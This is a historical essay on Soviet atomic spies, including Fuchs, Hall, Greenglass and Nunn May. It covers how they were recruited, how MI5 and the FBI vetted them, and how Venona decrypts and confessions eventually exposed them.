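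Kurnakov, whom the KGB called "Beck", questioned Hall about his family and his job. On Sunday 22 October he telephoned to say that Hall's philosophical views had intrigued him, and invited him home. Hall arrived the next afternoon, glanced around twice at the corner, and stood in the entryway for almost a minute as if unsure whether to ring. They talked in general terms for an hour. Then Kurnakov produced a newspaper cutting about flying bombs and asked if this was what worried Hall. Hall said it was much worse. He explained the bomb, said he wanted to protect the Soviet Union from blackmail, and took out his written report.

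Kurnakov had to decide on the spot whether to accept Hall's report. He reasoned that if Hall were working for the FBI, he would have held it back until a Soviet official was there to be caught with it. There was still the danger of a raid after Hall left, so Kurnakov's wife, who had already gone out "shopping" to look for watchers, took the report out of the house while her husband wandered the streets to draw off anyone following. Kurnakov asked Hall, half joking, why he wasn't afraid of betrayal. Hall answered that if a man so well known to the left could not be trusted, nobody could.

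Days later, Kurnakov had still not put Hall in touch with an official, and Hall's leave was running out. Hall sent his friend Saville Sax to the consulate with a copy of the report. Sax knew the name of the vice-consul, Vavilov, because his mother had met him at a charity reception. Vavilov was away, but his stand-in, Anatoly Yatskov, happened to be the KGB officer who handled atomic agents. Yatskov arranged to meet both young men in the city on the evening of 26 October. Sax did not mention Kurnakov, so Yatskov did not know that a KGB contact had received the same report that week.

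Hall told Kurnakov about the consulate. Kurnakov feared that the FBI would follow the official, so he advised Hall to stay away and send Sax with an excuse. He then watched the meeting, ready to distract anyone following. Sax and Yatskov were careful not to mention names, addresses or the bomb aloud. Hall went back to New Mexico without having met a Soviet officer.

New York reported all this by cable on 11 November, adding that handing over the report had been Sax's idea. Moscow replied five days later that the report was of great interest, but that Kurnakov should be kept out of the affair and Yatskov should take charge of Sax. It also asked for a full account of Hall and Sax, including why Hall had taken his report to Kurnakov in particular. A Moscow memorandum written soon afterwards wrongly dated Hall's visit to November, when he had already left.

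The arrangements stayed amateurish. In the spring of 1945 Sax took a bus to New Mexico, partly because it cost half as much as the alternative. Two officials stopped him as he got off, one checking for illegal immigrants and the other for deserters. He said he had come to look at the university, and he stayed three days and went to lectures. He then copied Hall's notes onto a newspaper in milk, which serves as invisible ink, and burned the originals. Yatskov struggled to develop the text and could not read some of the words. The station asked not to receive material that way again.

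### Fuchs and the German exiles

Fuchs already knew people who could reach the Soviets. Jürgen Kuczynski, an economist, led the German Communists in Britain from 1936 to 1942 and was in touch with the Soviet embassy. Through him, Fuchs met Simon Kremer, a GRU officer whose official job was secretary to the Soviet military attaché.

Fuchs told MI5 that he first went to the Soviets at the beginning of 1942. The Soviet date of August 1941 is probably right, because the GRU's list of his deliveries starts that September and Fuchs was recalling events from more than eight years earlier. If so, he went to them within about three months of starting work at Birmingham.

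It is less clear whether Fuchs offered his help or the GRU asked for it. Fuchs said that he had acted on his own initiative, but the GRU wrote that it had recruited him on Kuczynski's recommendation. Harry Gold, an American chemist who later became his courier, said Fuchs told him that he "could hardly believe it" when he learned that the Soviets wanted him. These accounts could all be true if Fuchs told a fellow Communist what he was working on and the GRU then made him an offer.

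Fuchs lost touch with the GRU when Kremer left Britain in July 1942, but the exiles restored the connection. That October Kuczynski's sister Ursula, herself a GRU agent, told her superiors that she had already met Fuchs at her brother's suggestion and collected material from him, and asked whether she should continue.

The KGB still knew nothing about Fuchs in August 1943, when Fitin complained that his officers and the GRU were pursuing the same scientists, and asked for the GRU's atomic agents. One of the names he gave was "May", which could mean that both services had noticed Alan Nunn May long before he handed over uranium in Canada. Vassiliev's notes contain little else that might concern Nunn May, because they come from KGB files and he worked for the GRU. Three months after Fitin's complaint, the KGB's London station independently came across Fuchs while checking another agent's friends.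 When officers asked Kuczynski about Fuchs, he refused to talk and behaved so oddly that they guessed Fuchs was already working for someone on their side.

The GRU handed Fuchs over in January 1944, when he was already in New York. Gold met him on 5 February. Fuchs carried a green book and a tennis ball, and Gold carried four gloves, so that they could recognise each other. Moscow forbade its own officers to meet Fuchs.

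Within months the KGB had lost contact with Fuchs. He missed a meeting in the summer of 1944, Gold missed the reserve meeting, and Fuchs moved to Los Alamos. Gold looked for him through Fuchs's sister, Mrs Heineman, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He called on her several times that autumn, at hours when her husband would be out, and brought sweets for the children. In November she told him that her brother had telephoned and was working in New Mexico. Gold and Fuchs met again at her house in February 1945.

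The KGB lost track of Fuchs again after the war. The Soviets had suspended their meetings with him, he had returned to Britain, and in August 1946 they did not know where he was. An officer who went to the agreed meeting place in London reported that it did not match its description. Fuchs said he had gone to the underground station named in the plan and found nobody there. He then asked German Communists in London, starting with Kuczynski's wife, to help him reach the Soviets. That is strong evidence of commitment, since the wartime alliance was over and the KGB was doing nothing to keep him. His requests also let several more people know that he had something to offer. When the British arrested him in 1950, Moscow listed those people among the possible causes.

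### Money

Two documents in Vassiliev's notes describe Fuchs's refusal of $1,000 in February 1945. Gold, who made the offer, wrote that Fuchs said he was making all he needed. The New York station's cable to Moscow reported that Fuchs said the Soviets needed the money more. He may have said both, but the cable gives the nobler reason, and the people who wrote it were not at the meeting. According to Gold, Fuchs did want one favour, which was to have his Gestapo file found and destroyed when the Allies reached Kiel and Berlin.

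The GRU's descriptions of Fuchs also became more flattering over time. In 1944 it reported that he accepted gifts of money, but in 1950, after his arrest, it wrote that he had not accepted payment.

Klaus Fuchs took money from the KGB in September 1947. Alexander Feklisov, his new handler in London, thanked him, spoke of Fuchs's sick brother and the cost of supporting his father, and handed him two packets of £100. Fuchs said he had read the papers on Nunn May's case and knew that Soviet officers gave people money to bind them, but he would take it to prove his loyalty. He then gave £100 back because people would notice if he had that much. In 1950 he told MI5 much the same story, though he dated the payment to 1946. He called it symbolic and a sign of his "subservience to the cause". He had little reason to tell both sides the same story unless it was roughly true.

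In late 1942 Engelbert Broda, an Austrian chemist at Cambridge, wrote a report on the British and American atomic work and gave it to a friend, whom the KGB called "Edith", to pass on to the Communist Party. When she asked him to meet a Soviet officer, he hesitated and said he had already written down everything he knew. He also said he hoped the officer would not be English, because English comrades were indiscreet. He met the officer in an underground station in January 1943. When the KGB once gave him more than he had asked for in expenses, he told his handler to give up any such ideas once and for all. After that the officers were afraid even to give him a present.

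Soviet officers preferred sources who were not motivated by money. In 1943 a scientist codenamed "Quantum" offered them his own theoretical work on the bomb, and Moscow decided he was unreliable because he was motivated only by money. When officers approved of a source, they usually wrote that the source worked "on an ideological basis". The phrase appears in the files on Fuchs, Melita Norwood and an industrial physicist in Detroit, and seems to have been a standard category. We can learn from it that a source did not bargain over money, but very little about what the source believed.

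Payment mattered more for the couriers. Gold had come to the KGB through a friend who found him a job during the Depression. The KGB helped pay for his engineering degree and, from September 1942, gave him $100 a month. His handler noted that Gold was grateful for the education and would do any kind of work.

### The Greenglass family

The Soviets recruited David Greenglass, who had not sought them out, through his family. An official of the American Communist Party had recommended his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, to the KGB, and Julius already ran a group of engineers for it. In late 1944 Julius and his wife, Ethel, talked to David's wife, Ruth, before she visited David in New Mexico. According to Julius's report, he first asked Ruth how deep her communist convictions went, and she replied that socialism was the only hope of the world. He then asked whether she would help the Soviet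 Union, and she said it would be a privilege. When Ethel mentioned David, Ruth said she thought he would feel the same.

Julius gave her instructions only after this. She was to ask David how many people worked at the camp, how the buildings were laid out and how well soldiers guarded them. She was to talk about it only outdoors and memorise the answers. Ethel added that David should keep quiet about politics for his own safety.

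David agreed, and Moscow was pleased because nobody would wonder why two brothers-in-law met. It sent Julius a list of questions, including requests for the names of camp workers with left-wing sympathies and for information about work at Los Alamos, which Moscow seems to have thought was a different place, forty miles from the camp.

Greenglass's motives were more mixed than Ruth's answers suggest. Family ties drew him into spying and kept him involved after his political interest had faded. When Gold collected Greenglass's material in June 1945, he left the couple a considerable sum of money and wrote that both were happy to receive it. In 1949 the KGB offered to pay for Greenglass to study in Chicago, plus $125 a month, so that he could renew his friendships with former colleagues there. He applied too late, and Ruth, who was expecting a baby, refused to leave her doctor. By the spring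 of 1950 Moscow was discussing his escape to eastern Europe. Julius told his handler that if Greenglass went, they should "make a good Communist of him", since he hardly read the party's publications any more.

### Recruitments that failed

In March 1942 the chemist Clarence Hiskey told a friend that he hoped the Soviets knew about the bomb. Within days of a report of the conversation, Moscow had sent its New York station seven questions for him, including how to separate uranium-235 and how to detonate the bomb. But the friend, whom the KGB called "Chap", reported that Hiskey seemed to regret having spoken. When they had dinner in April, Hiskey did not mention the bomb. He offered Chap a job on the project, then remembered that Chap had been an open Communist at university and that the FBI checked everyone.

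The KGB had trouble approaching Hiskey throughout because the people he trusted were Communists, and the FBI could easily find that out. After he moved to Chicago, the KGB tried to reach him through party officials, who collected letters of introduction. Moscow vetoed one proposed messenger because he had other work and another because the FBI was following him. The station spent $200 on a trip that produced nothing. In July 1945 it still had not reached him, and in August Moscow called the delay inexcusable. Hiskey appears in lists of atomic spies because of his dealings with a GRU officer, which the KGB seems not to have known about.

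Russell McNutt was already supplying drawings of the Oak Ridge plant, though officers noted in 1944 that Rosenberg was using him without his knowledge, so he may not have known where the drawings went. In February 1945 his employer offered him a job at Oak Ridge, where the KGB badly wanted a source. He turned it down because he had a family and a comfortable flat in New York, had put $20,000 into a summer hotel, and would have had a raise of only $5 a week, from $75 to $80. Moscow told the New York station to appeal to his sense of civic duty and promise him extra money, and suggested that a relative could run the hotel. Yatskov met him every two weeks from March. By May, McNutt's wife was ill and the company was no longer offering him the job.

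The KGB also failed with Oppenheimer. It noted in January 1943 that the GRU had been cultivating him since the previous June and that recruiting him did not seem possible, but it was still planning to approach him in late 1945. According to History News Network, one merit of Vassiliev's notes is that they exonerate many people. A file full of unsuccessful plans is good evidence that the target was not an agent.

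That October a physicist working for the KGB sounded out Weinberg, a Berkeley colleague of Oppenheimer's whom the KGB listed as a Communist. Weinberg agreed that the Soviet Union should have the bomb. But he argued that security was too strict to get papers out, that any accomplice might be an informer, that discovery would damage Soviet-American relations, and that Moscow would forbid the attempt if it knew. He thought in any case that left-wing scientists on the project would not let anyone use the bomb against the Soviet Union. The FBI detained the KGB's physicist the day after their second conversation and held him for three days.

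### Roy Glauber

Roy Glauber, who later won a Nobel Prize, had studied with Hall at Harvard and shared a room with him at Los Alamos. According to a cable of 30 June 1945 in Vassiliev's notes, Glauber complained to Hall early that year that the British and American governments were keeping the bomb secret from the Soviet Union. He said that he would tell the Soviets if he had the chance. Hall hinted that he had already taken steps, and asked what Glauber meant to do in practice. Glauber was frightened and took back what he had said. Two weeks later he moved out of the room, and the friendship ended.

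Hall was sure that Glauber would not report him. He said that Glauber shared his beliefs but could not act decisively when there was a risk. This was Hall's own judgement, made after he had taken the risk himself, and it reached Moscow through Sax and Yatskov. Glauber may have decided, when faced with a real choice, that spying was wrong, or he may never have meant what he said. He kept quiet, and when the FBI questioned him in 1966, he denied any knowledge of spying by Hall, according to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*, which dates Hall's disclosure to 1944.

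The KGB treated the incident as a disaster. Sax had taken weeks to mention it, and Moscow decided to consider Hall exposed. It blamed Yatskov for not training his agents and cancelled a plan for an officer to meet Hall. The story is probably true in outline, because nobody who passed it on stood to gain from inventing it. If so, Hall's secret depended for years on the silence of a man who had refused to join him.

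### What the recruits had in common

Most of the people in these files who passed atomic secrets had been Communists, or close to the party, before they had access to any. The KGB supplied opportunities, questions and sometimes money, but it did not have to persuade Fuchs, Hall or Broda that the Soviet Union deserved help. The agents' conduct supports the recruiters' reports that they were believers, though recruiters would like to report that in any case. Hall went from office to office looking for someone to take his report, and Fuchs did the same in 1946.

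The pattern also depends on where the KGB looked. It found candidates through party officials who knew the names of secret members, and it judged strangers by their history in left-wing politics. Kurnakov decided to trust Hall partly because Hall's political doubts resembled ones Kurnakov's own son had once had. A physicist with no such history, who wanted to end the American monopoly purely for humanity's sake, would have had nobody to vouch for him, and Soviet officers might well have taken him for an FBI plant. We therefore can't tell from the files how many such people there were.

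Believing that the Soviets should know about the bomb was also not enough to make someone a source. Hiskey, Glauber and Weinberg all said that they should know, and none of the three became a KGB source. Hall had Sax to encourage him and run his errands, Fuchs had the exiles, and Greenglass had a wife and a brother-in-law who had agreed on his recruitment before he heard of it. Glauber had only Hall, who asked him for a plan. Every successful recruitment that the notes describe in detail involved a trusted companion, though the cases are too few to prove that this made the difference.

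The same companions took many of the risks. Moscow kept its officers away from Fuchs and Greenglass and used Sax, Gold, Mrs Heineman and Ruth Greenglass instead. After the British arrested Fuchs in early 1950, Moscow soon recalled Feklisov and the officer who had been meeting Gold, but it did not propose moving the Greenglasses abroad until April. Ruth was recovering from serious burns and gave birth in May, and the family was still in New York when the FBI came for David in June.

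## What security files show about vetting and detection

The FBI arrested David Greenglass more than five years after he started spying, and the British arrested Klaus Fuchs more than eight years after he first passed on secrets. British police had heard in 1934, seven years before Fuchs joined the bomb project, that he was a communist. Vetting, the checking of a person's background and loyalties, had turned up the most important fact about him, but he still received his clearances.

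### Fuchs's clearances

The warning came from the German consul in Bristol, who told the city's chief constable that Fuchs had joined the Communist Party in Germany and spoken for it in election campaigns. After Fuchs's trial the prime minister, Clement Attlee, said that officials had looked into this report and found no support for it. *How atom spy slipped security net* (Reynolds, 2003), a BBC account of the MI5 files, found no sign in them of any such inquiry. The consul's information came from the Gestapo, which the British distrusted more than they distrusted Fuchs. Distrusting the Gestapo was a sensible general rule, but in this case its information was correct.

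In 1941 Rudolf Peierls wanted Fuchs to do theoretical work on the bomb at Birmingham. Most competent theorists already had important war work, and Peierls knew and respected Fuchs's physics. He later recalled, in a passage that Spartacus Educational quotes, that he had some difficulty getting Fuchs cleared and that officials at first told him not to let Fuchs know what the work was about. MI5 asked Birmingham's chief constable whether Fuchs had attracted attention through his politics or his friends. The chief constable replied that he had not, that Peierls vouched for him, and that Fuchs had promised to take only a "passive" interest in politics. The clearance therefore relied on assurances from Peierls, who needed an assistant, and from Fuchs himself.

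*What did you do to them Klaus?* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023), a study based largely on MI5's files about Fuchs's colleagues, explains that the wartime authorities cleared many scientists with communist sympathies whom they would have refused in peacetime. Winning the war came first, so MI5 was not simply careless.

Doubts about Fuchs returned in 1943. Daphne Bosanquet, a security officer, had an informant's report that he took part in the usual propaganda work among the refugees but was never prominent in it. She argued that he had done his job for some years without apparently causing trouble and could safely continue. Based on a two-week check of his mail, she also thought it unlikely that he was in close touch with anyone of interest. Her colleague d'Arcy Hughes objected that a clever man in Fuchs's position was unlikely to cause trouble, but might well be passing information to "undesirable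 quarters". A spy has good reason to behave well at work, so Fuchs's good behaviour could not distinguish him from an innocent refugee.

Fuchs went to America at the end of that year. Major Garrett of MI5 thought he was "rather safer in America", where he would find it hard to meet communists. In 1944 Garrett also advised against mentioning Fuchs's "proclivities" to the American authorities. Garrett relied on distance to keep Fuchs out of trouble, while leaving the people around Fuchs with no particular reason to watch him.

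Michael Serpell raised the matter again in 1946, when Fuchs was back in Britain and Alan Nunn May was in prison. He wrote that Fuchs's quiet political behaviour "does not in the least alleviate the danger to security". Roger Hollis, who later ran MI5, saw nothing to persuade him that Fuchs was likely to be a spy. Hollis himself later came under suspicion, but as Reynolds points out, several officers had reached the same view of Fuchs before him, so it needs no sinister explanation.

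MI5 eventually put Fuchs under surveillance in January 1947, after Henry Arnold, the security officer at Harwell, reported concerns about him in late 1946. It watched him for several months and also opened Peierls's letters until May. According to Kassimeris and Price, MI5 missed Fuchs's spying because he had temporarily stopped meeting his handlers. By September he was meeting Alexander Feklisov in London. The surveillance could only show what Fuchs was doing that spring, but he kept his post and access for nearly three more years.

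MI5 judged Engelbert Broda, the Austrian chemist at Cambridge, much more accurately. *The Viennese Connection* (Brown, 2009) traces his case through the files. When Broda joined the project, the department that employed him assured MI5 that he would not work on the more secret part. In May 1943 an MI5 officer wrote that there was "a definite risk" of his passing what he learned to the Communists. Broda had been meeting a Soviet officer since January. By May, reactor and bomb work had become so closely connected that he was seeing more of the secret side than anyone had intended. The department decided never to send him overseas but left him in Cambridge, partly because a senior official was sure that Broda's superior would tell him of any complaint within the hour.

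Vetting limited what Broda could learn by keeping him out of Montreal and Los Alamos. It worked on him because he was a well-known organiser among the Austrian communists in London, whereas Fuchs had been more discreet.

### Security on the American side

The Americans did not check Fuchs at all. An FBI summary records that the British mission had assured General Groves that British security had cleared all its members, and that the Manhattan Project never asked for an investigation of any of them. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that took over the project in 1947, cleared Fuchs for a visit that November based on a letter from a British official in Washington. Its general manager later explained that the commission accepted British and Canadian clearances just as those countries accepted American ones. Garrett's silence therefore mattered a good deal, because the Americans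 depended on the British to pass on what they knew.

The FBI could not easily have stepped in. In April 1943 the army took full responsibility for security on the project, and the FBI agreed that, for as long as the project lasted, it would not investigate anyone connected with it unless military intelligence asked. The agency that watched American communists therefore had no authority over the people Soviet officers most wanted to reach. It asked who belonged to the British mission and received Fuchs's name in March 1944, but did nothing further. The FBI compiled this history after Fuchs's arrest, when it had good reason to blame someone else, but the specific terms of the agreement support its account.

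Groves worried about Soviet spies, but he also wanted to keep the bomb secret from Germany and Japan, and he feared that Congress would discover its cost and cut off funding. After the war he argued that his security staff had mainly tried to prevent leaks and indiscretions rather than root out disloyalty. Dividing information by need to know suited that aim, because people can't let slip what they never learned. It also helped with the shortage of talent. Many of the best available physicists were refugees or held left-wing views, and Groves could employ them without trusting them with everything.

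The division partly worked with Nunn May. Groves noticed that he had visited the Chicago laboratory four times in 1944, by Brown's count, and stayed for up to a month. In December Groves asked James Chadwick, the senior British scientist on the project, to re-examine the arrangement. Chadwick interviewed Nunn May and reported in January 1945 that he had learned nothing in Chicago about the plutonium plant at Hanford and was "exceptionally reliable and close-mouthed". At about the same time, Moscow ordered its officers in Ottawa to contact Nunn May. After he was exposed, John Cockcroft, the head of the Montreal laboratory, estimated what he could have given away. Nunn May knew the Canadian reactor completely and the Chicago reactors from experience. He had no official knowledge of how the Hanford reactors worked, though Cockcroft thought he probably had a fair idea, and he could only have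 guessed at the roles of uranium and plutonium in the American bombs.

The same policy did nothing to stop Fuchs, because his job required him to know the design. Hans Bethe, who headed his division, told the FBI that Fuchs never tried to draw confidential information out of colleagues. Fuchs already knew as much as anyone and had little need to ask.

FBI agents interviewed many of those colleagues in February and March 1950, and none of them had suspected Fuchs. Richard Feynman thought Fuchs would probably call him his closest friend. The two had talked almost every night about politics, security and the exchange of scientific data, but Feynman could not remember a single opinion that Fuchs had expressed. Victor Weisskopf recalled that when Peierls criticised the Russians, Fuchs would reply that there was another side to it. Martin Deutsch said that in 1944 and 1945 almost every scientist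 at Los Alamos joined in discussions about whether to tell the Russians of the bomb, and that some argued scientists should do it themselves if Washington would not. Fuchs was the only one he knew of who never joined in.

Bethe likewise told the FBI that Fuchs always stayed out of political discussions. Feynman's memory of talking with Fuchs almost every night suggests that Fuchs did not avoid politics entirely. But if Deutsch was even roughly right, a security officer who collected reports of pro-Soviet talk would have had a file on nearly everyone except Fuchs.

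### Gouzenko and Nunn May

A defector's documents led to the first public exposure of an atomic spy. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk in the Soviet military attaché's office in Ottawa, defected with about a hundred secret documents. They described a network of agents in Canada, including an atomic scientist with the cover name "Alec", whom investigators soon identified as Nunn May.

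Chadwick thought the Canadians should detain Nunn May at once. The security services preferred to let him return to London as planned, hoping he would lead them to a Soviet network there. Gouzenko's information included Nunn May's next appointment, outside the British Museum on 7 October, but Nunn May never kept it. The British had sent all of Gouzenko's material to Kim Philby, head of counter-espionage against the Soviet Union at MI6, the foreign intelligence service. Philby was a Soviet agent and passed it straight to Moscow.

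MI5 now knew who the spy was but could not charge him on Gouzenko's evidence alone. It questioned Nunn May on 15 February 1946, and he denied everything. Five days later the interrogator brought up the appointment Nunn May had missed, and Nunn May confessed. Brown notes that his signed statement was the only admissible evidence against him.

MI5 first noticed Nunn May in February 1938, when someone saw him at a Communist meeting in a pub. As with Fuchs, the relevant fact was in the files before he joined the project. Nobody acted on it until an outside source prompted them to.

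### How Venona led to Fuchs

Soviet officers encoded their cables by turning the words into numbers with a codebook, then adding random numbers from a pad. Nobody can break such a cipher if the sender uses each page of the pad only once, but during the war the Soviets printed some pages twice. American codebreakers found the duplicates and, years later, recovered parts of many messages. The text had gaps, and most agents appeared only under cover names. To identify an agent, investigators had to match incidental details in the cables to a person's papers, travels and relatives.

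In the spring of 1949 the Americans showed British representatives what they had on an agent called "Rest". The search then went roughly as follows.

1. A cable of June 1944 mentioned a document, MSN-12, that Moscow's officers had received from Rest. British scientists in New York had written the MSN papers, which dealt with the separation of uranium. That pointed to a small group of people, or to someone who handled their papers.
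2. On 29 August 1949 the FBI obtained the document from the Atomic Energy Commission. The author was K. Fuchs. This was suggestive but not conclusive, because a colleague could have handed over Fuchs's paper. MI5 treated both Fuchs and Peierls as prime suspects.
3. Rest had become "Charles" in October 1944. A cable that November reported that Charles had not left for Britain but was at "Camp 2", the Soviet name for Los Alamos, and that he had flown to Chicago and telephoned his sister. Fuchs had made an official trip to Chicago late that year, while Peierls stayed at Los Alamos.
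4. Fuchs had a married sister in Massachusetts, Kristel Heineman, whom Harry Gold had visited when he was looking for him.

Each of these facts could have fitted someone else, but only Fuchs fitted them all. The FBI then searched its other records and found his name in the notebook of Israel Halperin, a Canadian mathematician whom the police had detained after Gouzenko's defection, and on a list of communists and Soviet agents in a captured German document. It also found that his sister's husband had belonged to the American Communist Party. Each connection was weak evidence by itself, and although the authorities had held the notebook since 1946, investigators did not connect the evidence until the cables gave them a reason to.

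The method fails when a cover name is matched to the wrong person. In 1999 an article in The Spectator accused Peierls, who had died four years earlier, of being one of nine Soviet agents on the project. The article drew on a cover name, "Fogel" and later "Pers", that belonged to an agent in New York who was supplying plans of a plant. Peierls was at Los Alamos at the time, and Vassiliev's notes later confirmed that the agent was Russell McNutt.

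### Fuchs's confession and the arrests that followed

The Venona cables identified Fuchs, but using them in court would have revealed to the Soviet Union that the Americans were reading its messages. The British and American governments therefore needed him to confess, as Williams explains in *The Fuchs Case*, and nobody mentioned the codebreaking during the prosecution.

Fuchs gave investigators a pretext to interview him when he told Arnold that his father was moving to East Germany. William Skardon of MI5 came to Harwell on 21 December 1949, ostensibly to discuss the problem, then told Fuchs that MI5 had precise information that he had passed secrets to the Soviets in New York. Fuchs denied it. Skardon came back in January and let Fuchs believe that he might stay at Harwell if he told the truth. According to The New York Review of Books, Fuchs confessed partly in an unrealistic hope of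 redeeming his situation.

Skardon's report, reproduced on Spartacus Educational's *William Skardon*, describes how Fuchs came to confess. Fuchs was under obvious strain and said that Skardon would never persuade him to talk. They went to lunch, where Fuchs seemed preoccupied and then suggested that they hurry back to his house. There he said he had decided that answering was in his best interests. He had apparently already confessed to Erna Skinner, his lover and the wife of a Harwell colleague. If he had kept denying that he spied, MI5 would have had no case.

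The FBI had to wait almost four months to ask Fuchs who his American courier was. The British allowed no interview before the trial, and afterwards the Home Office said there was no precedent for letting a foreign agency question a prisoner. Sir Percy Sillitoe, the head of MI5, argued that a new interrogator might ruin the trust Skardon had built with Fuchs. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, was outraged, and the FBI complained that the delay had seriously impaired its search for the courier. The British gave way in May. At first they insisted that the agents avoid atomic matters and never admit that the interview had taken place, but they dropped both conditions after American protests.

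Fuchs identified photographs of Harry Gold during the interviews, which began on 20 May 1950. Gold made a statement to the FBI on 22 May. The agents clearly suspected Gold before they reached London, since they had his picture to show Fuchs.

From there, each arrest depended on the previous suspect talking. Gold named Greenglass, whom he could identify only because the KGB had used one courier for two spies. Greenglass confessed, named Julius Rosenberg, and later testified against him and Ethel. The Rosenbergs admitted nothing, and the United States executed them in 1953. Because Julius stayed silent, the FBI could not prove anything against McNutt, whom Julius had recruited. The confessions also did not lead to Theodore Hall, who had never worked with Fuchs and had his own couriers.

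### Why nobody charged Hall

Hall was easier to identify than Fuchs. A November 1944 cable gave his real name and age and said his father was a furrier. According to The Nation, the codebreakers identified him in 1949 and the FBI opened its inquiry in April 1950. In March 1951 agents questioned Hall and his friend Saville Sax separately, for three hours, in the FBI's Chicago office. Hall said he had never given secret information to anyone and nobody had ever asked him to. The FBI dropped its intensive surveillance of both men in February 1952. In 1963 an MI5 officer invited Hall, by then working in Cambridge, to ease his conscience by confessing, and he declined.

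The usual explanation for why Theodore Hall was not prosecuted is that the government would not reveal Venona, had no other evidence and could not get a confession. The Nation disputes this and argues, based on the FBI's file on Hall's elder brother Edward, that arresting Theodore would have ruined a man the air force needed. Edward was an air force major who designed rocket engines for missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Hoover told the air force about Theodore in January 1951. He asked in March to interview Edward, but his agents had to wait until June. The air force then promoted Edward within two months and closed its own inquiry into his loyalty in October. The historian Peter Kuznick adds that prosecutors tried the Rosenbergs without revealing Venona, and could have charged Hall with lying to the FBI or threatened his wife with prosecution. The Soviets also already knew about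 the codebreaking from William Weisband, a translator who had worked beside the codebreakers.

The comparison with the Rosenbergs is the weakest part of this argument. Greenglass and Gold testified in that case, so prosecutors did not need the Venona cables. They had no witnesses against Hall, because Sax would not talk and Roy Glauber kept silent. Charging Hall with lying would have required proof, which was in the cables. He married in 1947, so prosecutors could hardly have presented his wife as a conspirator in what he did during the war.

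Weisband was suspected of betraying the codebreaking itself, but his year in prison was for contempt of court, after he failed to appear before a grand jury. Since the government would not bring an espionage case against him, it is not surprising that it did not bring one against Hall.

The Nation's evidence is a suggestive sequence of dates. The air force told the magazine that it had no file on Edward Hall, and the main testimony about General Carroll, who ran the air force's investigations, is his son's opinion that he would have been willing to obstruct Hoover. No document shows the air force asking the FBI to stop. Edward Hall's missile work may help explain why the FBI so quickly lost interest in his brother, whom it believed to be a spy, which does seem odd for 1952. But the lack of a witness is enough to explain why there was no trial. Nobody charged McNutt either, and he had no brother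 in the missile programme.

### How long detection took

The table gives the time from each spy's first known act until Western authorities could say with some confidence what the spy had done. In the last three cases, it gives the time until historians or a defector could do so.

| Spy | First act | Identified | Years | What led to the spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Nunn May | 1945 | 1945 | Under 1 | Defector's documents |
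| Theodore Hall | 1944 | 1949–50 | About 5 | Decrypted cables |
| David Greenglass | 1944 | 1950 | Over 5 | Courier's confession |
| Klaus Fuchs | 1941 | 1949 | 8 | Decrypted cables |
| Oscar Seborer | About 1945 | 1955 | About 10 | Informant in the Communist Party |
| George Koval | 1940, as an agent in the US | From 1954 | About 14 | FBI inquiry |
| Melita Norwood | 1930s | 1990s | About 60 | KGB archivist's notes |
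| Russell McNutt | By 1944 | 2009 | About 65 | Notes from KGB files |
| Engelbert Broda | 1942 | 2009 | About 67 | Notes from KGB files |

The median delay is about ten years. The true figure is probably higher, because a table of known spies leaves out those who haven't been found. Some of the spies with the longest delays had drawn attention earlier. MI5 suspected Broda from 1943 and the FBI looked into McNutt in 1950, but neither agency could confirm that its suspect was a spy. One MI5 officer wrote in November 1945 that he had always suspected Broda of scientific espionage. The British let Broda go home to Vienna in 1947, and renewed their interest in him in 1953, after MI5 learned from the newspapers that his former wife had married Nunn May.

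Seborer and Koval had both left the country before the FBI learned they were spies. Seborer was already living in the Soviet Union when an informant mentioned him in 1955, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The FBI, which had a valuable informant to protect, kept the matter in classified files. The documents that led historians to Seborer became public only in 2011, according to Live Science's *Identity of Fourth Soviet Spy Who Stole US Atomic Bomb Secrets*. He died in Moscow in 2015, four years before Klehr and Haynes published his name.

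In at least eight of the nine cases, the decisive information came from the Soviet side or from inside the Communist movement, through cables, files, a defector, a courier or an informant; Koval's case is unclear. Prosecutors then relied on confessions because they could not use the secret sources in court. No one in the table was caught because a vetting officer refused a clearance or a colleague reported a suspicion. Clarence Hiskey, who is not in the table, is a partial exception because his dealings with a GRU officer drew attention to him during the war.

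This comparison is somewhat unfair to vetting, because any would-be spy it kept off the project never became a case. But vetting had found that Fuchs, Broda and Nunn May had communist views, and the authorities still gave them access because they needed physicists and the Soviet Union was an ally. Better checks would not have helped much unless the authorities had also been willing to do without these men.

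### The cost to other scientists

Even a very good test for disloyalty would have flagged mostly innocent people. Los Alamos had about 2,000 staff at most and four known spies. Suppose a test far more accurate than any in the 1940s had flagged nine in ten spies and only one in twenty loyal staff. It would have picked out three or four spies and about a hundred innocent people, nearly thirty for each spy.

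Arnold's inquiries at Harwell uncovered communist connections among junior researchers, and by May 1948 the laboratory had dismissed three of them. Fuchs was head of theoretical physics there at the time and was still spying.

After Fuchs's arrest, MI5 intercepted the letters and calls of several atomic scientists to see how they reacted. It heard Peierls's wife, Genia, ask him on the phone whether he was in the same danger. She wrote to Fuchs in prison that other scientists would now be suspects even to their own friends, "because if you could, why not they". Managers at Harwell moved some members of Fuchs's division to administrative jobs, and others left for good. MI5 also pressed Herbert and Erna Skinner to give up a trip to New York to see her seriously ill father, and kept a file on them until at least 1953.

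The government's main reform was positive vetting, which meant investigating a person instead of only checking the files for anything against him. A committee that Attlee set up in April 1950 recommended it for about 1,000 posts, and ministers approved it in November. Officials then found eighteen people at Harwell who were suspected of some kind of communist link, and thought five of the cases serious enough to put those people's jobs at risk.

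Bruno Pontecorvo, a Harwell physicist, fled to the Soviet Union during the search for another Fuchs. Arnold had questioned him twice that spring and arranged for him to move to a university post. Pontecorvo later said the pressure of vetting made him leave. He had reason to blame someone else, and he had lied to Arnold about being a communist. But no one has found evidence that he spied before he left, so the search may have driven a first-rate physicist to the Soviet Union.

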